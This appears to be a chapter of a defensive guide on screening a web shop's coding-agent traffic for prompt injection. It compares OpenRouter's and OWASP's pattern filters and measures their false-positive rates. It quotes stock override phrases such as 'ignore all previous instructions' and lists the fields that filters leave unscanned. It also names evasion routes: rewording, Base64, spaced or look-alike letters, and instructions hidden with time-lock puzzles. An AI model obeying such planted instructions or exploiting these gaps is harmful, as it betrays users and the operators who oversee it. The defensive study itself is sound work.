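OpenRouter's version of the "system override" pattern begins and ends with `\b`, which marks the edge of a word, so a comment about "filesystem overrides" no longer matches. Its "reveal prompt" pattern is broader than OWASP's and allows words such as "your" and "hidden" in the middle.

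The hardest decision is how much of a phrase to require. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* lists the bare phrase "you are now" among its example keywords to block. The web shop's login page probably contains the sentence "You are now logged in", which would trigger the filter as soon as an agent worked on that page. OpenRouter's pattern for a changed identity matches "you are now" only if a suspicious term, such as "unrestricted", follows within about 40 characters. It allows the login page but misses role-switching phrases without such a term.

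OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection* listed 33 patterns in mid-2026. The table groups them by purpose and, for most groups, gives a harmless line that also matches.

| Family | Patterns | What they look for | A harmless line that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override phrases | 9 | Commands to ignore, forget or replace instructions | "New instructions: run the setup script first" |
| Special modes | 3 | Developer, admin, debug or maintenance mode | "Enter maintenance mode before the upgrade" |
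| New identity | 6 | Claims that the model is a different AI or has no limits | "You are no longer limited to ten discount codes" |
| Safety rules | 3 | Commands to bypass or disable safeguards | "Fixes a flaw that let users bypass security restrictions" |
| Hidden prompt | 5 | Requests to show the application's instructions | "Show the prompt again after an invalid entry" |
| False labels | 5 | Text posing as a system, assistant or tool message | "System: Windows 11, Firefox" |
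| Control markers | 2 | Special strings that separate messages for the model | Code that handles chat formats |

False labels imitate the markers that the agent's software puts around messages. The patterns match role names in brackets or tags, or at the start of a line, but programmers also use these names for other purposes. For example, Maven, a common build tool for Java, lists a project's authors under a tag named `developer`, which matches one of the patterns. Control markers are a better sign of an attack because few people have a reason to type them. A project that handles chat formats can exempt its own files.

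Requests for the hidden prompt threaten the company that wrote it. For the web shop, that is mainly the agent's maker, so filtering this family of phrases helps the shop less than it would help the developer of a public chatbot. The shop could leave the family out of its filter or only log matches.

The filter must also run quickly on text that an attacker may have written. Some regular expression engines, including the one in Python's standard library, try the possible ways to match a pattern one after another, so a badly written pattern can take an extremely long time on certain inputs and stall the filter. MuleSoft's *Regex Prompt Guard Policy* avoids this by using a matching library whose running time grows linearly with the length of the text.

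### Flagging, redacting or blocking

OpenRouter's customers choose one of three actions for a match. They have very different consequences when the matching text is a legitimate file.

| Action | What the model receives | What the user sees | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The original file | Nothing unusual | A log entry and the model's response to the original |
| Redact | The file with a placeholder for the matched text | A normal answer, possibly based on damaged text | A log entry and the model's response to the altered text |
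| Block | Nothing | An error, if the agent's software displays it | A log entry and the type of pattern, but no response |

Suppose the stranger's report of the doubled discount is genuine and includes the line "System: Windows 11, Firefox". With flagging, the agent reads the report and fixes the code, and the match appears in the log. Redaction replaces the label with `[PROMPT_INJECTION]` and leaves the rest of the line intact. This does little harm in a bug report.

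Redacting a source file is riskier. The shop may well have a test that feeds "Ignore all previous instructions" to its own filter. After redaction, the agent sees the placeholder in that test and may write it back into the file. Many agents edit by quoting the old text exactly, and an edit that quotes the placeholder would fail because the placeholder is not in the file.

OpenRouter's redaction can also remove much more than the matched phrase. If a match appears only in the normalised copy, the filter cannot locate the corresponding characters in the original, so it redacts the whole text part, which may be an entire file. For JSON tool-call arguments, it replaces every string value, including those that did not match. An agent's record of an earlier edit could lose both the file's name and the code the agent wrote.

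Redaction is also weak against a real attack, because an override phrase usually introduces an order that remains when the phrase is removed. PromptGate's *Prompt Injection* documents a similar filter that offers only blocking, because masking has no useful meaning for an injection attempt. Blocking is the better choice for code. Redaction suits a telephone number or password, where the matched text is what needs to be kept from the model.

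When OpenRouter blocks a request, it returns HTTP status 403 (Forbidden). The reply also includes the type of pattern it detected, as Moberg (2026) explains in *Guardrails*. A developer can use this to find the offending line if the agent's software passes the information on.

A coding agent resends its history with each request, so a line that triggers the filter once will trigger it again on the next request. Work stops until the agent drops that line or the user starts a new session. A single "System:" in a bug report could cause this.

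Different parts of the shop may need different actions. Cloudera lets administrators choose an action for each pattern. OpenRouter sets the action in a guardrail, a group of rules that administrators can assign to particular people or access keys. If several guardrails apply, OpenRouter uses the strictest action. The shop could flag matches in general and block them for the small agent that sorts new issues. If the filter wrongly blocks an issue, a maintainer only has to label it by hand.

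### Logging matches and starting in flag mode

OWASP's *Input threats*, in its AI security guidance, recommends logging the date, time, user, inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The model version is also useful. A filter for a coding agent should also record the matched pattern, the channel the text came through, the action taken and the agent's next tool calls. Without the tool calls, a maintainer who finds a flagged issue cannot tell whether the agent obeyed it.

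A single line in a file may produce dozens of log entries during one task. Counting entries would exaggerate the problem, so the maintainers should count distinct texts. They should also restrict access to the log, because Open Identity Platform's script writes whole requests to it, and a coding agent's requests contain source code and sometimes passwords.

OpenRouter advises customers to test the filter on representative traffic, ideally in flag mode, before they enforce it, because it can flag harmless inputs, such as a prompt about security testing. How often these false positives occur depends on what a company writes. If the web shop's bug report form has a "System:" line, flag mode will reveal the problem on the first day without stopping anyone's work. Block mode would reject every such report, and marking the match as a mistake afterwards does not release the rejected request.

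The filter only counts matches, so someone has to read them and decide which are harmless. The trial also offers no protection, because flag mode forwards real attacks unchanged. The maintainers should therefore keep approval for commands switched on until the trial ends. The log doesn't record attacks that match no pattern, so a week with few or no matches is weak evidence that nobody is attacking.

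Once the shop knows its common false positives, it can exempt them. OpenRouter's allowlist holds up to 200 active phrases. The filter masks these phrases before matching its patterns, so it still checks the text around them. Exemptions do not affect the checks for scrambled words and encoded text.

The allowlist applies to the whole account. If the shop exempts "ignore previous instructions" because one test contains it, the filter will also skip the phrase in a stranger's issue. Exempting the complete line from the test is safer because the filter then skips only exact copies of that line. A company that runs its own filter can also limit an exemption to a particular file.

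### Checking coverage against the real channels

A filter cannot match phrases in text it does not scan, even if its list of patterns is perfect. OpenRouter publishes a list of what its filter leaves out, which many buyers will not get from their vendor. The right-hand column shows what each omitted item typically contains in a code-generating system.

| Not scanned | What it may contain |
|---|---|
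| Tool-call arguments sent as a JSON object instead of a string | Commands, new file contents |
| File, image and audio parts | Attached documents, screenshots of a bug |
| Refusal parts | The model's earlier refusals |
| The `prediction` field | The expected output, often the current version of a file |
| The `reasoning` and `reasoning_details` fields | The model's earlier working, which may repeat text it has read |
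| Blocks in a provider's own format that OpenRouter forwards unchanged, such as Anthropic's `search_result`, `web_search_tool_result`, `document` and `tool_result` | Search results, documents, tool output |

OpenRouter adds that the list is not exhaustive and that any field it forwards without inspection reaches the model unscreened.

Anthropic's `tool_result` blocks deserve the most attention because the filter does not scan blocks that OpenRouter forwards unchanged. OpenRouter would scan the text of an issue if the shop's agent sent it in an ordinary tool message. If the agent sends it in one of these blocks instead, the log will show no match, just as it would for a harmless issue.

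MCP tool descriptions are another likely gap. They are part of the tool definitions, not the messages or tool-call arguments, so a scan of only messages and arguments would miss an instruction in a description.

Coverage can also change without the customer doing anything. In June 2026, OpenRouter described a scan of "all user-supplied message content" and did not mention Unicode normalisation. By November, the default scan covered messages of every role and included the normalisation. An update to the agent can also change the format of its requests. The shop should repeat its check after an update to either program.

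The maintainers can plan this check from the table of channels they made when they traced the risk. In a test copy of the project, with the filter in flag mode, they can put one stock phrase from OWASP's guidance into an issue, a source file, an error report and a tool description. After the agent reads each one, they check the log for a match. If a channel produces no match, they must either scan its text earlier, for example in the tool that fetches error reports, or rely on other safeguards for that channel.

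OpenRouter describes pattern screening as "a filter, not a security boundary" and tells its customers to keep permissions and human approval where the tools run. FINOS expects blocklists and regular expressions to catch only the simplest cases. If the shop's reporting tool reaches its model through another provider, the shop's customers' delivery notes never pass through OpenRouter's filter.

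## Measuring the filter on programming text

A trial in flag mode shows the web shop's maintainers how often their filter finds a match. Before they let it block anything, they need to know how many attacks it would stop and how much ordinary work it would interrupt. Three rates express this:

```
detection rate      = attacks flagged / all attacks
false positive rate = harmless items flagged / all harmless items
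precision           = attacks flagged / all items flagged
```

Research papers often call the detection rate "recall" or the "true positive rate". An item is a text that the filter checks as a single unit, such as an issue or a file.

Maintainers can calculate the filter's precision from a trial log once somebody has read the matches and decided which were attacks. They can also get a fair estimate of the false positive rate from the log, because nearly everything a filter checks is harmless. To measure the detection rate, they need a test with known attacks, since a missed attack leaves no entry in the log.

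### OWASP's filter on its own test strings

OWASP's cheat sheet supplies 14 attack strings for testing its sample filter, which is short enough to work through by hand. The table shows how many strings the July 2026 version flags in each of the cheat sheet's four groups. The last column shows how many the filter would flag if it also required a scrambled word to differ from the keyword.

| Group | Strings | Exact patterns only | With the scrambled-word rule | With the rule repaired |
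|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrambled or misspelled words | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Variations on a stock phrase | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Text planted in outside material | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The exact patterns catch four strings, three with "ignore all previous instructions" and one with an announcement of developer mode. The scrambled-word rule catches four more, but only two of them because of scrambled words. It matches the other two by accident because they contain correctly spelled keywords such as "ignore", and the filter misses both once the rule is fixed.

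Those two belong to the group that most resembles the stranger's issue, and the repaired filter catches nothing in that group. Three strings are far too few to give a rate. But a single score of 6 out of 14 would hide that all the successes came from other kinds of text, so it is better to report results by kind.

Six strings get past both parts of the sample:

- a request for the hidden instructions in different words
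- a role-playing request
- a phrase in Base64
- a misspelling that changes the length of the word
- a phrase with spaces between its letters
- an HTML image tag that would send data to an outside server

OpenRouter's larger filter checks for encoded text, misspelled phrases and letters separated by spaces. The image tag contains no instruction, so a phrase filter is the wrong tool for stopping it.

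The cheat sheet also has a function that runs the strings through the whole sample pipeline and returns the share it blocked as a "security score". The function tests no harmless inputs, so a pipeline that rejected everything would get a perfect score. It also counts any reply containing "cannot process" as a block, so the filter's result would improve if the model itself refused in those words. Calling the filter's detection function directly is a better way to measure the filter.

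### Eight harmless lines of code

The other half of the test uses these eight harmless lines. Four contain one of the sample's keywords, and the other four are ordinary lines that a web shop might use.

| Harmless line | Purpose | Exact patterns | With the scrambled-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@Override` | Marks a Java method that replaces an inherited one | Passed | Flagged |
| `total = price  # type: ignore` | Tells a Python type checker to skip the line | Passed | Flagged |
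| `DELETE FROM baskets WHERE expired = 1` | Clears old baskets from a database | Passed | Flagged |
| `os.system("clear")` | Runs a command that clears the screen | Passed | Flagged |
| `def apply_discount(total, code):` | Begins a Python function | Passed | Passed |
| `for item in basket:` | Begins a loop | Passed | Passed |
| `import json` | Loads a standard library | Passed | Passed |
| `git commit -m "Fix doubled discount"` | Records a change | Passed | Passed |

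Together, the two tests give these rates:

| Version of the sample | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patterns only | 4 of 14 (29%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| With the scrambled-word rule | 8 of 14 (57%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| With the rule repaired | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The comparison illustrates a trade-off, but it does not estimate any rate in practice. Four of the eight lines were chosen because they contain keywords, so the 50% does not measure how often real code would trigger the filter. The zeros are no more informative, because even with eight randomly chosen lines, a filter that flags 30% of harmless lines would pass all eight about once in 17 tries.

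The false positive rate also depends on the unit of text being tested. An agent usually reads a whole file at once, and one `@Override` is enough to flag a 500-line Java file. The rate per file can therefore be much higher than the rate per line, so a test should use text in the same portions that the filter will receive.

### What sanitising does to a source file

None of the three rates covers the damage that OWASP's sanitising step does to text the filter has passed as harmless. Suppose the maintainer pastes in this part of the shop's code:

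```python
# ---- Discounts ----
MAX_ORDER = 10000

def apply_discount(total, code):
    if code == "SPRING":
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

All three versions of the filter pass it, which a test would record as a correct result. The sanitising step then produces this:

```
# - Discounts - MAX_ORDER = 10 def apply_discount(total, code): if code == "SPRING": total = total * 0.9 return total
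```

Since the first line was a comment, Python would now treat the entire text as a comment and run none of it. A good model could probably guess the original layout, but it could not recover the order limit of 10,000. If it rewrites the file from this copy, the shop may refuse any order above 10. The widely used test card number 4111111111111111 would likewise become 41.

The step cuts text off after 10,000 characters, or about 250 lines of 40 characters each. It doesn't mark the cut, so an agent looking for a fault on line 300 would receive a file that seems to end before that line.

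The maintainers can measure this damage by sending harmless files through the whole pipeline and comparing the output with the input. For code, the share of altered files should be zero, but OWASP's step alters every file with more than one line.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

In the tests above, attacks outnumbered harmless items by 14 to 8. Real traffic is very different, and this has a large effect on precision. Suppose a filter checks 100,000 items, of which 10 are attacks. It detects 60% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items. (All of these figures are invented.)

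| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless items | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Of roughly 1,006 alarms, 6 are real, so the precision is 0.6%. If reading an alarm takes one minute, somebody spends nearly 17 hours to find six attacks, and four others have got through. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate:

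```
precision = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))
```

Detecting more attacks would barely improve the filter's precision, which would be only 1% even if it caught all ten. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the precision to almost 6%. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one harmless item in 17,000.

Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the same effect for a trained detector in *PIDS-Bench*, a set of tests for injection detectors. The detector's precision was 89% when one item in ten was an attack and 7% when one in a thousand was. A vendor that tests its product on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts can therefore advertise a much higher precision than customers will get if attacks are rare.

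Real attacks may be much rarer than one in 10,000. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found an attack in about one in 3.3 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. At that frequency, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 33,000 false alarms for every attack. The count covers only attacks in text that GitHub hides from human readers, so the true frequency is higher. The frequency also varies between projects, and 19 of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. The web shop can expect few attacks, but one that steals its customers' data could still ruin it.

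False positives also add up within a single task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for agents, therefore reports both the rate per tool output and the share of tasks with at least one flagged output. If an agent reads 50 harmless items during a task and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering the filter, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. In block mode, a false alarm can stop the task. *PromptShield* (2025) argues that no provider would want to deploy a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. At 3% per item, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-item task would be 78%.

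### What pattern filters flag in real text

Many people on code-hosting sites write about prompt injection without attempting it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* searched a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 suspicious phrases before settling on another method. Excluding text by repository owners and the output of AI review tools left 123 candidates. A reading of these found that 116 were false positives.

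| Kind of false positive | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English, such as "return exactly" or "new instructions" | 53 |
| Vulnerability reports and security discussions that quote attacks | 29 |
| Tests of sanitisers and injection detectors | 12 |
| Notices against AI, checklists, games | 22 |

The precision was thus about 6%. The false positive rate was still very low, because there were only 116 false alarms and GitHub users create more than 20 million issues and pull requests a month. About a third of the false alarms came from text written by people working on security. A company that tests its own filter in its own repository produces the same kind of text.

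An ordinary test can also miss a filter's false alarms on such text. Shire and Kim wrote a small pattern filter for override phrases, role-playing, requests for the hidden prompt and signs of encoding. On their ordinary test of 3,918 texts, including 2,070 attacks, it caught 3.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. They then ran it on 1,472 harmless texts about subjects such as security and prompt design, and it flagged 337 of them (23%). Including those texts in the ordinary test would have lowered the filter's precision from 100% to about 18%.

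The researchers chose or wrote these texts to be difficult, so 23% does not predict the rate for any particular repository. But the comparison shows that a false positive rate means little without a description of the harmless text used to measure it.

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) reports a similar profile for 75 hand-written patterns, with 99.2% precision and a 14.1% detection rate. These figures cannot both come from the 524 test cases that the paper gives as their source. That set has 248 attacks, so a 14.1% detection rate means 35 were caught, and a single false alarm would then lower precision from 100% to 97.2%. The figures may come from a larger set. Narrow patterns would be expected to have high precision and a low detection rate on ordinary text.

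Broader patterns have the opposite problem of flagging too much harmless material. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested scanners on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. A set of rules in YARA, a pattern language that security analysts use to recognise malware, flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills but also 49 of 60 harmless ones. Its precision was 60%, compared with 57% for flagging every skill. The scanners look for harmful code as well as injected instructions, so the figures apply only loosely to a phrase filter.

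*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined why another regular-expression scanner for agent skills raised false alarms. One rule meant to find injected code matched any call to a function named `compile`, including `re.compile()`, which Python programmers use to prepare a regular expression. The rules for leaked credentials matched examples in documentation and made-up passwords in tests. The study estimates that at most 1.1% of that scanner's alarms were correct, even assuming it found every malicious skill.

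### Building a test set from the shop's repositories

Since rates depend heavily on the text, the maintainers should measure their filter on their own text. They can take a random sample from each channel they traced, such as issues, source files, documentation and error reports, and keep each item in the form the filter will receive. Random samples will contain few of the texts most likely to cause trouble, so the maintainers should add a separate group of those.

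| Harmless text to add | Why it may trigger the filter |
|---|---|
| Security documentation, advisories and incident reports | They quote attacks |
| The filter's own patterns and tests | They contain every phrase it looks for |
| Setup guides and manuals | They give the reader orders |
| Rule files | They are instructions to an agent |
| Code for chat formats, logs and build files | They use labels such as "system" and "developer" |
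| Certificates, images and encoded settings | They contain Base64 |

Most of the false positives in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) came from legitimate text that resembles instructions, such as documentation for system commands. This supports including manuals in the test sample. Results for the added group should be reported separately, because combining them with the random sample would make the filter look worse than it is in daily use.

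The choice of harmless items can bias the result in the other direction. *Do Not Mention This to the User* drew its 150 harmless skills from a pool that static analysis (scanning code without running it) had not flagged. A pattern filter tested on such a set would seem to have fewer false positives than it does, because the earlier scan had already removed many of the harmless texts likely to trigger it. Shire and Kim followed the better practice of choosing their public texts by topic, regardless of whether any detector flagged them.

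Repeated text also distorts the results. GitHub copies a project's issue template into each new issue, so one matching line in a template can produce hundreds of matches. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 60% of the findings that remained after two rounds of automatic classification consisted entirely of template text. The maintainers should keep one copy of each template in the test set and note how often it appears.

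Someone then has to label the items, preferably without knowing what the filter decided. Shire and Kim had two people independently judge 200 of their harmless texts, and the two agreed on 199. They agreed less often, 75.5% of the time, on whether a text was also related to security. A team can simply count an item as an attack if its author is trying to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. Under this rule, an advisory that quotes an attack is harmless. Some models might still follow the quoted attack, so the label does not guarantee that the text is safe for a model to read.

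The maintainers can start with OWASP's attack strings and the 43 attacks from GitHub issues and pull requests, which the researchers have published. The GitHub attacks are closer to what the shop faces because they targeted real agents. Any such list is fixed, so it is a weak test of how the filter would handle an attacker who revises the text after each failure.

Before changing any patterns, the maintainers should set aside a smaller part of the collection to use only for the final measurement. They can adjust the filter on the rest. Copies and close variants of a text have to stay in the same part. Corll found that 18.6% of the test data for one detector also appeared in its training data, which would have made the detector look far better than it was. He now separates the test data first and compares digital fingerprints of the texts to confirm that none appear in both parts.

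The number of harmless items needed for the test depends on the false positive rate the maintainers want to demonstrate. If a filter flags none of *n* randomly chosen harmless items, its false positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 items with none flagged, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A small company can collect that many source files and issues more easily than it can label them, so it might read everything the filter flags and only a random sample of the rest.

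### Setting thresholds and allowlists

The highest practical false positive rate depends on how much time the maintainers have to read alarms. If the shop's agents read 5,000 distinct items a month and the maintainers are willing to look at ten false alarms, the limit is 0.2%. To be confident that the filter meets this limit, they would need to run it on about 1,500 harmless items and get no false alarms.

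A pattern either matches or does not, so a pattern filter has a threshold only if someone adds a score. OWASP's sample adds one in the step that decides which requests a person should review. Each of six words, including "password", "admin" and "system", adds one point, and each of three phrases adds two. A request with at least three points goes to a reviewer.

The highest score among the 14 test strings is two, for the string about developer mode, so none reaches the threshold of three. But a settings file for Django, a framework for Python websites, can easily reach it, because such files commonly contain a database password, the name `django.contrib.admin` and sometimes the name `FileSystemStorage`, which includes "system". Long files have more chances to score points than short issues, so the score partly measures length.

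Counting matches has the same weakness. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the YARA rules raised 106 alerts on the average harmless skill and 60 on the average malicious one. A threshold on the number of alerts would have treated many harmless skills as more dangerous than malicious ones. Choosing the filter's action based on which pattern matched and which channel the text came from avoids this problem.

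The maintainers have to settle on a rule, whatever it is, before the final measurement. *Passing the Test You Trained On* points out that choosing a threshold on the same harmless texts used for the evaluation favours the detector, because in practice a company must choose its threshold in advance.

Each exemption on an allowlist also covers an attacker who uses the same words, so the shop should grant few. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) gives an example from a public library of skills for research agents. The library's maintainers found that three rules of a security scanner repeatedly flagged skills for reading their own access key and calling their own service, and they documented this as a known false positive. They left a fourth rule with a similar name off the list because one of its alarms had revealed a real fault.

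The web shop can handle its exemptions the same way, recording the reason for each and the name of whoever read the flagged text. After adding each exemption, it should rerun the attack strings to check whether the filter now misses any it used to catch.

Exemptions for issue templates should require an exact match. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* used a looser comparison, which also accepted text that contained the template and was up to twice as long. That was reasonable for a study in which people then read the remaining items. In an allowlist, the looser comparison would let a stranger add a paragraph of instructions to the shop's bug report form and have the filter skip all of it.

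## Why a fixed list of phrases misses attacks

More patterns and better normalisation will raise a filter's detection rate on known attacks, but they help much less against an attacker who chooses different words. Code repositories also make filtering harder because they are full of legitimate instructions that can look just like planted ones.

### The argument from rewording

David C tells builders to be wary of "deny-listing", or blocking content already known to be bad. His example is a filter for "ignore previous instructions", and his objection is that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack and avoid the filter. The argument runs as follows:

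1. A filter has a finite list of patterns, and each pattern describes certain strings of characters.
2. People can word the same request in a practically unlimited number of ways. A sentence with ten places where any of three wordings would do already has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions.
3. The model responds largely to meaning, so many of these versions affect it similarly. The filter compares characters, so it misses any version that no pattern describes.
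4. The filter's builder has to cover every version that works on the model, but an attacker needs only one that the builder left out.

One regular expression can match an unlimited number of strings, so a finite list is less limiting than it seems. But patterns broad enough to cover most rewordings also match a lot of harmless text. The YARA rules described earlier, for example, caught most of the malicious skills but also flagged most of the harmless ones.

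The wording of an injected instruction also affects whether a model follows it. Liu and colleagues found that changing the text around a planted instruction can turn an attack that always fails into one that almost always succeeds. An attacker who rewords a request to avoid the filter may therefore end up with one that the model ignores, but trying again takes almost no effort.

Some kinds of failure are easier to repair than others.

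| Kind of failure | Why the filter finds no match | What its builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | No pattern covers the wording | Add patterns and accept more false positives |
| Another language | The patterns are in English | Add patterns for other languages |
| Altered characters | The normalisation does not cover the change | Extend the normalisation |
| Divided text | No single part contains the whole phrase | Join the parts before matching |
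| Text in an image | The filter reads only text | Extract the text first |
| No suspicious phrase | The request reads like ordinary work | Nothing, with a list of phrases |

Even a careful filter has gaps that can be repaired. OpenRouter states that its filter's table of look-alike letters covers only those visually identical to Latin ones. The filter joins the text parts of a message before matching when it flags or blocks, but not when it redacts, so redaction can miss a phrase split across parts. This is another reason for the web shop to prefer blocking.

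Tests on reworded attacks give very different results. The repaired OWASP sample caught none of the three strings planted in outside material. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a test on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained a reworded injection in the same businesslike tone as the surrounding text. The full detection engine caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The component that compares each passage with the text around it caught none of the attacks on its own, so the detections came from regular expressions and a table of substitutions.

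The patterns probably did well because some rewordings kept a telltale term, such as "system prompt" in one of the paper's examples. An attacker who plants a request to change the web shop's checkout code would have no reason to mention the system prompt.

### Instructions that belong in a repository

Some files in a code repository exist to give instructions to coding agents, so instructions there are less suspicious than in a customer's letter to a bank's chatbot. *Agent READMEs* (2025) collected 2,303 of these files, written for Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot, from 1,925 repositories.

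*On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025), a study of 253 rule files for Claude Code, found that they prioritize commands for the agent to run. Many also define a role for the model. These definitions may well begin with "You are", so a broad pattern for role-switching phrases would flag them. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that earlier research also found directives to the agent to be a recurring theme in rule files for Cursor.

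README files tell people how to install and run a program, and issues ask for changes to it, so a harmful instruction can read like an ordinary project rule. In the AIShellJack tests, the planted commands looked like routine debugging steps. Whether an instruction is harmful often depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for. For example, an instruction to delete a database and build a new one could be harmless if the user gave it to an agent working on the web shop, but harmful if an attacker planted it.

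| Where the agent reads it | Who wrote it | What the user asked for | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's rule file | A maintainer | Run all the tests | A normal way to start with clean test data |
| An issue | A stranger | Fix the doubled discount | An attack or a serious mistake |
| A copied library's README | The library's author | Try the library's examples | Normal, if the examples have their own database |

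The wording could be identical in all three cases. A filter that receives only the text has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about at least one. Neither a longer list nor a more intelligent filter can change this if the text is still the only input.

*Skill-Inject* (2026) includes this difficulty in a test of agents that load skills. It has 30 injections that no agent should obey and 41 "contextual" ones, which may be legitimate or harmful depending on the circumstances. The researchers paired the contextual ones with real tasks to make 126 test cases. An agent cannot do well on these cases by refusing everything that looks risky, because some of the instructions are legitimate.

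OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) raises the same objection to "AI firewalls", programs that try to separate malicious inputs from ordinary ones before an agent receives them. OpenAI writes that these usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. In its example, an email posing as a follow-up to a meeting included ordinary tasks alongside a claim that the reader's assistant had permission to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside service. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

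The shop's filter could take a little of the missing context into account. A gateway can often distinguish a tool result from a user's message, and the repository's history records who changed each line. But a maintainer may have merged a stranger's text into the rule file without reading it closely. The filter could also check the user's request, but a regular expression can't determine whether deleting a database helps to fulfil it.

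### Theoretical limits on filtering by meaning

Comparing characters is not enough, so an obvious remedy is to filter by meaning. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied the limits of this approach for systems that block forbidden content. They call a filter semantic if its rule concerns meaning, such as "no malware", and syntactic if its rule concerns form, such as a list of banned words.

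Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, limits semantic filtering of programs. If some programs have a particular behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. A filter therefore cannot always determine whether code is harmful, or whether step-by-step instructions amount to a harmful program.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers. It also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A practical filter can classify most programs correctly and reject the ones it cannot check. Antivirus software has the same theoretical limit, and people still find it useful.

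Their main result on output does not need unlimited memory. It supposes that the user can tell the model to encode its answer by any reversible method, and that the filter's builder does not know which. If the user can decode the answer, the encoded version of a forbidden text must count as forbidden too. Now take any permitted text *x* and any forbidden text *y*. Some reversible method *g* turns *y* into *x*:

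```
g(y) = x
```

A permitted text might be a disguised version of a forbidden one, so the filter has to block it too. The same is true of every permitted text, so the filter can be consistent only if it blocks everything or permits everything.

This proof assumes that the model can carry out any such encoding without mistakes and that the user wants the hidden content. In indirect injection, the user is the victim. The model's output also often goes to a shell or database, which can run a command only in a form it understands. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well a check on commands would work.

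Glukhov and colleagues do not prove a comparable result for input, which is what a phrase filter checks, but they argue that input containing programs raises the same problem from Rice's theorem. They also note that a program can always check for a fixed pattern. Their theorems therefore place no limit on finding listed phrases, but they give good reason not to treat a text as safe just because it contains none. A syntactic filter strict enough to accept only inputs approved in advance could offer more assurance, but an agent that could read only pre-approved bug reports would be of little use to the shop.

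Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, did prove a result about input. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which a person can create quickly but others can solve only after a set amount of computation. Their puzzle asks for the value of:

```
r^(2^t) mod n
```

Here, *n* is the product of two secret primes. The puzzle's creator can use the primes to take a shortcut, but anyone who does not know them has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row.

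In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random data. A language model normally chooses at random among possible words as it writes. The attacker uses the data to make those choices instead, which produces a harmless-looking prompt. The target model recovers the data from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden instruction. A filter that is much faster than the model does not run long enough to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

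The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide the data, and that the filter is much faster than the model. A phrase filter certainly meets the last condition. But the target is a model built specifically to decode hidden instructions, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. (They also prove versions that cover slower, more powerful filters, but in those the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for the attacker to use.)

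Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that once seemed contrived have led to real losses. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a platform for digital contracts, that used a seemingly theoretical flaw to steal more than $60 million. The attack is a good reason not to assume that a theoretical weakness will stay theoretical, but it is not evidence that any current coding agent decodes hidden instructions in this way.

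Together, the two papers show that nobody can guarantee that a filter will work for every model and every input, but neither estimates how many attacks a practical filter would miss. The instruction to delete a database is a more immediate problem for the web shop because it requires no cryptography and no specially built model.

### How often real attacks use stock phrases

How much rewording matters in practice depends on how many attackers reword their attacks. The large surveys published so far do not give the share of real attacks that contain override or role-switching phrases, mainly because several of them used such phrases to find the attacks.

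In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and, with two additional sources, confirmed 15,387 injections. They grouped texts that shared most of their words into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. About 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task. Role-playing and new identities together appeared in at most about 5%.

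Khodayari and colleagues assigned this label by meaning, so the 99% is not the share that a list of override phrases would catch. The label covers nearly all the copyright notices in the collection, including ones that forbid training AI on a page. The researchers also found the injections by searching for known indicators, which would miss any attack without one, so they call their figures a lower bound. Most of the injections were aimed at programs that collect web pages, and coding agents may attract different ones.

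Google described a similar search of the public web in April 2026. It looked for popular phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the results and had people check them. Most of the real attempts were simple, but the number of malicious ones rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google warns that the method might miss uncommon wording.
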